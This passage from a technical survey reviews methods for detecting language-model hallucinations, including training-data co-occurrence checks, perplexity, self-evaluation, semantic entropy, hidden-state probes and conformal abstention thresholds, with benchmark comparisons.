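One test question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare enough to trigger a search, and the model then correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski, but it named his mother as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occurred together in the training text, so the program searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model gave the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. A rival method that relies on the model's own uncertainty failed on this question because the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, with little sign of uncertainty, and the method then searched using his name.

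Suppose a model states that the general Li Jing conquered the Arab Empire, the invented campaign from the experiments on Classical Chinese. Both names are probably common enough in four trillion tokens to pass the first check. The second check extracts the triple (Li Jing, conquered, Arab Empire). If no stretch of text contains both names, the program searches for "Li Jing conquered", which should find his real victory over the Turks. But a single page on the Tang dynasty could mention both his campaigns and a later battle against Arab armies. The count would then be one, and the false claim would pass. The check could also reject a true claim about the Arab Empire, because historians often write "Caliphate" instead, and the program would not count those pages.

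### How much the counts helped

Min and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They counted names in the 4-trillion-token text used to train OLMo-2. For models from other developers they used the same text as a stand-in. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer:

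| Model | 2Wiki, no retrieval | 2Wiki, best rival | 2Wiki, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, no retrieval | HotpotQA, best rival | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
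| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

The methods compared with QuCo-RAG include some that always retrieve documents and some that do so when the model seems uncertain. More retrieval alone does not explain QuCo-RAG's better results. With the smallest OLMo-2 model, a method that searched after every sentence averaged 6.9 searches per HotpotQA question, against 4.5 for QuCo-RAG, but got only 14.5% right.

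On 2WikiMultihopQA, removing the check on the question lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 32.7% to 30.2%, and removing the check on the answer lowered it to 27.6%. Without any retrieval, this model did better when the names were more common. It answered 12.8% of questions correctly when the average count was zero, and between 24% and 30% when it was above 500.

These results show that counts are a good guide to when a search will help, but not how well counts separate true statements from false ones. That would matter more if the program declined to answer instead of searching. Min and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They analyzed 200 wrong answers from each benchmark and found 385 false sentences, of which the co-occurrence check had flagged 190. In 123 of the 195 it missed, the two names did occur together in the training text, but the sentence stated the wrong relation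 between them. The sample may understate how well the check works, because it leaves out questions where flagging a false sentence led to a right answer.

They also tried a stricter check, which flags a sentence if the exact phrase formed by its subject, relation and object never occurs in the training text. This raised the share of false sentences flagged to about 79% and accuracy by just over two points, but the program had to search 39–51% more often. They do not report how many true sentences either check flags. The stricter check could flag many, because most true statements can be worded in many ways.

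### Counting words instead of linked names

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti, Mo and Nie (2025) tested how well counts from the training text predict, on their own, whether an answer is right. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They broke each question into overlapping strings of one to five tokens and averaged how often these occur in the training text. They did the same for the answers with strings of one or two tokens, and also counted whole answers and key phrases from the questions.

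Question counts had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of factual questions. They had no predictive value on CoQA, where the model takes its answer from a passage in the prompt. The answer's frequency was a strong indicator on CoQA, but its relation to accuracy on the other two sets was irregular, and very common answers were often wrong. The probability the model gave its own answer was the best single predictor on all three.

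The researchers then trained small decision trees to label answers right or wrong, using equal numbers of each. The last two columns add counts to the answer's probability, along with the probability of the question:

| Questions | Answer probability alone | With average counts | With n-gram scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% | 71.2% |

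The n-gram scores measure how often each string's last token follows the ones before it. The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks because a simple cut-off on the answer's probability was right 64.2% of the time there, and results varied widely between runs. On the same questions, one tree used the counts to isolate 57 bad outputs, including cases where the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer. Spotting malformed output is useful but different from detecting fabrication.

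These weak results are compatible with QuCo-RAG's gains because the two methods count different things. A question about someone's mother consists mostly of very common strings, even if the person is obscure. Whether two particular names occur together is better evidence about the fact. The standard for success also differs. A poor detector can still raise accuracy if its false alarms only trigger occasional unnecessary searches, but a program that declined to answer on the same evidence would withhold many correct answers.

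### When familiarity causes the error

Frequent associations can lead a model to the wrong answer, although counting relies on familiar facts being safer. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-7B a sentence about a successful singer born in New York. Adding that he had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York.

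Sun and colleagues looked for such triggers systematically, by finding groups of words that produced the same false answer even when they replaced the rest of the prompt. They then searched the model's training text and calculated

documents containing both the trigger and the false answer / documents containing the trigger

This share correlated with how reliably the trigger produced the false answer (correlation 0.72). A co-occurrence check would miss such errors because the false answer and the words that prompt it often occur together.

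Even current models can make mistakes of this kind about facts they know. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and ask which of two similar people fits the description. Most of the description fits both, but one fact rules out one of them. An illustration in the paper describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model that follows the strong link between relativity and Einstein will overlook the "not" and choose Einstein.

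Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, each in its setting with little or no reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low rate may be misleading. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. More reasoning reduced its error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

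Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often associations appear in the training text, but they could not measure this because the developers don't publish the text. They tested a simpler version of the idea, that models prefer famous people, and the results went against it. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that scientist was the more famous one and 13.5% of the time otherwise. If frequency causes the errors, it must be the frequency of a particular link, such as one between a person and a prize, rather than of the person's name.

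A small follow-up, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), provides the missing causal evidence. Tong, Bai and colleagues further trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in a pair shared several facts, but the researchers varied how often the training text linked a shared fact to each person. The more unequal the exposure, the more the fact shifted the model's preference towards the person it was linked to more often. The size of this effect differed greatly between models. Between equal exposure and the most unequal, the measured shift rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

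The same study suggests a way to catch these errors without searching the training text. A program removes the keyword that most influenced the answer and has the model answer again. If the keyword was misleading, the model often switches to the right answer, and if it was a genuine clue, the model tends to become undecided. The method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.91 on questions about scientists for which the model had learned the relevant facts.

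Models can also answer from a frequent association when the training text doesn't contain the answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models trained on text in which surnames were often paired with a particular attribute. When asked about people who were not in the training text, the models tended to give the attribute linked to the surname. The stronger the link was in training, the worse several methods for detecting such answers performed.

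### Limits of searching the text

Most leading developers do not disclose their training text, so checking a claim against it requires a substitute. QuCo-RAG's results with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat suggest that public text can work, probably because web pages and Wikipedia make up much of what all these models learn from. But an average gain over 1,000 questions does not make the count for any one claim reliable. The model may have learned a fact from a licensed book that the public text lacks, or from a page published after the index was built. Even when the public text contains the fact, the model may not have retained it if it saw it only once. The singleton rate does not account for such forgetting, because it estimates only facts missing from the training text.

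Exact matching also misses a fact when it is stated in different words. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token strings in NQ-Open's questions never occur in 1.3 trillion tokens, although many are as ordinary as "asked king to send him". In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built a search that also finds phrases with similar words. In 1.4 trillion tokens, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, so an exact search for the first would miss almost everything relevant. Their search took less than 0.3 seconds for 95% of test queries, but it cannot match "U.S." with "United States". Exact matching has the same problem with code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first after variables were renamed, because each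 new name broke up the matching text.

Some true statements may never have been written down. For example, perhaps no document mentions both Li Jing and Napoleon, though their dates show that Li Jing died more than a thousand years before Napoleon was born. If a model correctly inferred this, a check for co-occurrence would still flag the statement. QuCo-RAG partly avoids this problem by training its extractor to ignore conclusions, such as sentences beginning with "Therefore", but this also leaves false conclusions unchecked, including those a model draws from true facts.

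## Estimating doubt from the model's answers and activations

Most people who use a language model cannot search its training text, but they can look for signs of doubt in the model itself. They can check the probability the model assigned to its answer, ask it whether the answer is true, or repeat the question and compare the answers. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine its internal state. Each method produces a confidence score.

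Researchers usually test these scores on different models and questions, which makes the published figures hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on the same set of answers, from models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The most relevant of its question sets here are TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

### The probability of the answer

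Calculating the perplexity of an answer takes almost no compute. Perplexity averages over the tokens, which keeps long answers from looking doubtful just because they are long, but can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model gives the year in its answer a probability of only 20%. If the answer is the year alone, written as one token, the average probability is 20%. If the answer is a sentence of 20 tokens and the model gives each of the others 99%, the geometric average is 91%.

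Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, depending on the model. It did much worse in Kazei's test of Qwen3-1.7B, where many questions were about obscure or recent facts. The average token probability was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident false answers averaged about 0.95. Answers in which the model said it didn't know also had high probabilities.

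### Asking the model to check its answer

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied a score called P(True). A program puts the question and the model's proposed answer into a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. It then compares the logits z that the model gives to the words "True" and "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_True − z_False)))

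A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal logits give 50%. The program needs only one more pass through the model, because it reads the probabilities of the next word and does not wait for a written reply. (Having the model write a percentage is a different method, which a later section covers.)

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured P(True) in Qwen3-14B. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.65 on the web-search questions of NQ-Open. Its values were also much too high. When the researchers released only answers with a P(True) above a cut-off, 36% of the released TriviaQA answers were wrong across cut-offs of 65% and 85%. Rescaling P(True) using 500 held-out questions improved its calibration but not its ranking of answers.

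The researchers labelled 8,000 of the model's answers to TriviaQA questions right or wrong and trained a small set of added parameters to predict the label. This improved the ranking, raising AUROC to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on NQ-Open, although the training included no NQ-Open questions. These figures depend on automatic grading that rejects any answer not on a list. A person who reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right. The reviewed responses were not a random sample, so this doesn't give an overall error rate, but it suggests that some apparent mistakes in such tests are grading errors.

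Some methods estimate whether a model can answer a question before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this from the question alone. *Query-Level Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version based on self-evaluation that needs no training. An early estimate can help a system decide whether to look something up before the model writes a bad answer.

All these checks are limited because the model judges the answer with the same knowledge that produced it. If it learned a popular myth as fact, it may well approve the myth. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of self-evaluation was only 0.55 to 0.65.

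### Asking the question again

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time it is asked, while guesses should vary. A method called SelfCheckGPT uses this idea and needs only the model's text, so it works with commercial chatbots that don't provide probabilities. In the version that Li, Fang and colleagues tested, the model writes five more answers with some randomness. A smaller model trained to detect contradictions between texts compares each sentence of the original answer with these new answers. The most contradicted sentence determines the original answer's score.

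SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, about the same as for perplexity. But for 100 questions to a model with 3 billion parameters, SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out three steps:

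1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, so "1642" and "She was born in 1642" count as the same answer.
3. The program calculates the entropy of the groups.

The simplest formula, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, estimates the probability pₖ of each group k by its share of the answers:

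H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose someone asks ten times for the year in which a minor official was born. Five answers give 1642, three give 1645 and two give 1651. The entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit used when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same year give an entropy of 0, and ten answers with different years give the maximum of 2.30. Other versions of the calculation weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers.

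Tests of semantic entropy have produced different results. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Li, Fang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.71, while Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report 0.91 in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Perplexity scored about 0.90 in both tests, so the questions were probably about equally hard. The difference may come from how the answers were grouped by meaning. Li, Fang and colleagues had to replace the usual model for comparing meanings because it didn't run on their system, and any answers the replacement grouped incorrectly would distort the entropy.

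Semantic entropy is about as slow as SelfCheckGPT because the model has to answer each question several times. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate of how the model's answers are spread over different meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a classifier to predict the entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer.

### The same wrong answer every time

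If all ten answers give 1642, the semantic entropy is 0 whether or not the official was born in 1642. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that Tan and colleagues identified such self-consistent errors. The test sampled 15 answers per question and picked out the false answers that all 15 repeated. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied across samples and 0.46 on errors that did not.

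An AUROC slightly below 0.5 is expected because each repeated error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. A right answer can at best match that value, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 however many samples the program takes.

Tan and colleagues found these errors at least as common in larger models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* also describes a 2026 study by Ding, who sampled 50 answers to each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper's own finding is that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. This weakens the hope that better models will make sampling more reliable, since current models typically reason at length.

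Semantic entropy shows a related weakness on TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it. Its AUROC there was 0.54 to 0.60, and even these figures may be too high. None of the AUROCs in the *OpenHalDet* tables is below 0.50, even for test sets of a few dozen answers, where a useless score should often fall below 0.50 by chance. The calculation seems to have used whichever direction separated the answers better, which would hide any score that ranked them backwards.

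### Changing something between attempts

Since asking the same question again can reproduce the same error, some researchers change the prompt the second time. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) give a model a multiple-choice question twice, first with the usual four options and then with "I don't know" inserted at a random position. The program keeps the answer if the model picks it both times and otherwise declines to answer.

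They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Added together, their results for the original models are:

| First answer | Changed to "I don't know" | Changed to another option | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 138 | 807 | 956 |
| Wrong | 21 | 301 | 322 | 644 |

The method withheld exactly half of the wrong answers and about one in six of the right ones. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers withheld and the share of right answers kept, which here is 0.67.

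The models hardly ever chose "I don't know". Nearly all of the benefit came from switches between ordinary options, so the new option may have helped mainly because it changed the list. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test whether reshuffling the options or adding an irrelevant fifth one would help as much.

The paper compares methods by adding the wrong answers given to the right answers withheld. This total fell from 40.3% of questions to 29.4% with Second Guess and to 32.6% when the models checked their own answers. The 32.6% figure seems too low. On one benchmark, judging by the reported precision, self-checking reduced Llama's right answers from 80 to 58, but the total counts only the 9 wrong answers and omits the 22 right answers lost. The advantage of Second Guess over self-checking is therefore probably larger than the paper reports. Second Guess cannot detect the 322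 wrong answers that did not change, which is the same problem as before.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, address false answers that a model gives with high probability. Their paper, in the *Findings* of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, calls this "outside-boundary confidence" because the question lies outside what the model has learned. Their method runs the model several times with random variation and measures how stable its answer is. They combine this measure, which they call Answer-level Intrinsic Cognition, with ordinary output uncertainty to try to separate a model's uncertainty about things it has learned from its confidence about things it has not.

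The combined score outperformed strong uncertainty-only methods on three sets of questions and with models of various sizes, with larger gains on questions designed to provoke fabrication. Whether the score can catch an error that every ordinary sample repeats probably depends on where the randomness enters. Randomness that affects only the choice of words is likely to produce the same error again, but disturbing the internal computation might change a guess more easily than a well-learned fact.

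### Training a probe on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input and predicts whether the answer is right. The simplest kind is linear:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of numbers in the model's internal state at some layer and token. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b using answers already labelled right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged.

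A trained probe requires very little computation. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation and can run before the answer appears. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports on linear probes applied after the model had processed the question but before it wrote anything. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted success better than the models' own stated confidence. The main restriction is that only someone with the model's weights can see its internal states.

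Li, Fang and colleagues tested several probes. One, SAPLMA, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA and, more impressively, 0.75 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA, where every method based on the output did poorly. But they trained the probe on 60% of each question set and tested it on questions from the same set, so it could have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

Kazei checked for this by training other classifiers on only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted right answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers, which is within the noise, and it did slightly worse on obscure facts. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's advantage was 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two sets of factual questions. Kazei points out that Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently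 and wrongly, while the reports on the other two model families describe no similar stage. This training may have strengthened the internal signal, but nobody has tested that by training the same model with and without it.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer is not much help. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had models write detailed answers to thousands of prompts about science, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. This produced about 25,000 labelled answers.

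A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

Labelling every token of a false phrase as false would also give the probe some incorrect training labels, since in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe to give at least one token in a false phrase a high score and every token in a true phrase a low score. The score for a name is the highest score of any of its tokens. They also tried a stronger version that adds trainable parameters (a LoRA adapter) to the language model. This can change what the model writes, so they added a penalty that keeps its output close to the original.

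The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probes' training data did not include the medical prompts or the mathematics problems.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

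The probes had a large advantage on long answers, but the better probe still missed 28% of the invented items in long factual answers when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer as soon as any token scored too high. Reducing fabrication substantially this way also lost about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

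One of their experiments complicates the idea that a probe detects the ignorance of the model that wrote the text. When they passed one model's text through a different model with its own probe, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The second model has no access to the first one's internal state, so its probe must rely on what the second model has learned or on features of the text typical of fabrication. Probes on larger models did better, which fits the first explanation.

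Probes for invented names are also poorly suited to detecting false relations between real things. "Li Jing conquered the Arab Empire" is false, although the general and the empire are both real. The labelling process sometimes marked whole phrases in such cases, so the probes may catch a few of them, but Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as the main limitation of their approach.

### How the methods compare

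The AUROC ranges in the first five rows are for the five models that Li, Fang and colleagues tested. The probe in the fifth row is SAPLMA.

| Method | Access required | Extra computation | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 | False answer in expected wording |
| Self-evaluation, such as P(True) | Token probabilities | One more pass or short reply | 0.76–0.88 | 0.55–0.65 | Learned misconception |
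| Agreement (SelfCheckGPT) | Text only | Five more answers and comparisons | 0.72–0.92 | 0.63–0.67 | Error repeated in every sample |
| Semantic entropy | Text, sometimes probabilities | Five more answers and grouping | 0.70–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 | Error repeated in every sample |
| Hidden-state probe | Model weights | Under 0.1% after training | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | Errors unlike its training examples |
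| Second Guess | Text only | One more prompt | 0.67 on multiple-choice questions | – | Wrong choice that survives the change |
| Combined score | Repeated runs and output uncertainty | Several more runs | Better than uncertainty alone on three question sets | – | Probably false answers that stay stable |

For ordinary trivia, repeated sampling estimates doubt only slightly better than perplexity, which takes about a hundredth of the computation. The main advantage of repeated sampling is that it works without access to the model's probabilities.

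The output-based scores were also weaker in the largest model. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.91 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.79 with Llama 3.3 70B, and that of SelfCheckGPT fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Obeso and colleagues saw a similar fall for perplexity and semantic entropy, while their linear probe improved slightly. The reason may be that a larger model's remaining errors are more often consistent. But this compares only two models, and the scores also worked better on the 8B model than on a smaller one.

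### Probes on subjects they were not trained on

A probe can look accurate because it has learned a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found one in RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, summarise articles and turn structured data into prose. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of its responses to the data task and in about half of the others. A rule that flagged every response to the data task had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA's 0.70. A probe could identify the data task perfectly from the model's internal state because the task's prompts have a distinctive format. Probes trained on RAGTruth had AUROCs close to 0.5 on SQuAD, which asks questions about passages. These tasks test faithfulness to a supplied text, though, not knowledge of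 facts the model should have learned.

Probes for factual questions can fail just as badly. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth, HaluEval, their AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the model's internal states did contain the information, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one the first probes used. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern more generally, with better transfer between tasks whose directions overlapped. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that hidden-state probes lose an average of 0.30 in AUROC outside their own domain.

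Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on judging whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.59 on the sentence task.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got more encouraging results with probes trained on general trivia, which also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on varied sets of other factual questions. In Kazei's tests, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage when moved between three sets of factual questions, but the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost theirs. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests an explanation for these mixed results. It found that confidence signals carried over between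 question sets that require similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did carry over from factual writing to mathematics, perhaps because their training examples were so varied. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 in AUROC on short ones, while those trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones. Variety also helped in *The Confidence Manifold*, where training on three question sets at once raised AUROC on a set not used in training by 23 to 42 percentage points in the three models the paper describes in detail. A developer who wants to catch invented battles should therefore include invented events and many other kinds of error in the training examples, since training only on trivia may never require the probe to distinguish a real campaign from a plausible false one.

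## Choosing when to decline

A system can use a confidence score to decide when to decline, by not answering if the score falls below a cut-off. To pick the cut-off, a developer can run the model on held-out questions with known answers and find the lowest value that keeps the error rate acceptable among the questions it still answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets its cut-offs on held-out questions and claims no formal guarantee for later questions.

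A cut-off chosen like this can be too lenient by chance. If 28 of the 400 held-out answers that score above it are wrong, the measured error rate is 7%, but the rate over thousands of later questions could easily be 9%. This kind of error is more likely when someone tries a hundred cut-offs and keeps the most lenient one that looks safe.

### Adding a margin for error

Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use held-out examples, called a calibration set, to set limits that come with a guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version that works with any uncertainty score:

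1. The model answers every question in the calibration set. Each answer gets an uncertainty score and a label, right or wrong.
2. For each possible cut-off, a program counts the answers that would reach the user (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
3. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the long-run error rate.
4. It chooses the most generous cut-off whose bound is within the developer's limit. If there is none, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

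The simplest bound is Hoeffding's:

bound = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the chance the developer accepts of the bound being too low. With 28 errors in 400 answers and δ = 5%, the bound is 7% + 6.1% = 13.1%, so this cut-off fails a limit of 10%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from the exact binomial distribution, is about 9.5% for the same counts, so the cut-off passes.

Testing many cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the proof divides δ by the number of cut-offs. Dong and Shinnou's experiments skipped this division, and their published procedure keeps searching after a cut-off has failed, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the experiments. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, validly avoids the division by starting with the strictest cut-off, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure.

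With δ = 5% and a limit of 10%, the guarantee is that at least 95% of calibration sets will lead either to no cut-off or to one that keeps the long-run error rate among the answers given at 10% or less. This rate is an average over all of those answers. Answers just above the cut-off are usually worse than the rest, so an individual answer may have less than a 90% chance of being right. If a false answer about an invented battle passes the cut-off, the user cannot detect it from the guarantee.

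Dong and Shinnou tried the method on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy over ten answers as the score. These are their results on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over random splits into calibration and test questions:

| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered, 5% limit | Wrong among these | Answered, 10% limit | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
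| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

The method could not meet the 5% limit for the smallest model in 34 of 100 splits, or for an older model, Vicuna 7B, in 99. Its guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. Here an answer counted as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so a wrong year in an otherwise matching sentence might well pass.

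Xu and colleagues, whose geometry score an earlier section described, instead let the developer choose what share of questions to answer, then estimate how many of those answers will be right. With 999 calibration questions and a target of 40%, the program sets the cut-off at the 400th lowest uncertainty score. If later questions resemble the calibration set, the chance of answering one is between 40% and 40.1%. Suppose the model got 500 of the 999 right, and 350 of those 500 are within the cut-off. The formula then gives a lower bound of 87.2% on the chance that an answer is right, slightly below the observed 87.5% (350 of 400).

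That small difference is a reason to treat the second figure as an estimate. The formula uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were its true accuracy, without allowing for sampling error. The geometry score did better than any other score tested, but on average across six sets of questions, 25% of the answers given were still wrong.

### When the questions get more obscure

All these guarantees assume that calibration questions and later questions are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nobody could tell which were which. Wagner warns against quoting such a bound without this assumption.

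Suppose a developer calibrates a history tutor on questions about famous rulers and battles. Among the answers above the cut-off, 7% are wrong, and the method certifies a limit of 10%. Students then start asking about local rebellions and minor officials, and many false answers score well. If 30% of the answers to obscure questions that pass the cut-off are wrong, and these make up a fifth of all answers given, the overall error rate is

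0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 30% = 11.6%

The calibration was correct for the questions it used, but the limit on the error rate no longer holds for a student who asks only about minor officials. That student gets an error rate of 30%.

Including obscure questions in the calibration set helps the guarantee hold on average, but not necessarily for that student. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) acknowledged this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, which introduced a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on biographies in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. The target was for at least 80% of the filtered biographies to contain no false claims. A single threshold achieved 81% overall, but 74% for people whose pages had few views and 85% for those whose pages had the most.

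Noh and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each level of popularity and combined the scores of three models. With a target of 90%, all three groups reached 90% or 91%. The filter kept about a quarter of the claims, compared with 1% for the single threshold, so the better scores mattered as well as the grouping.

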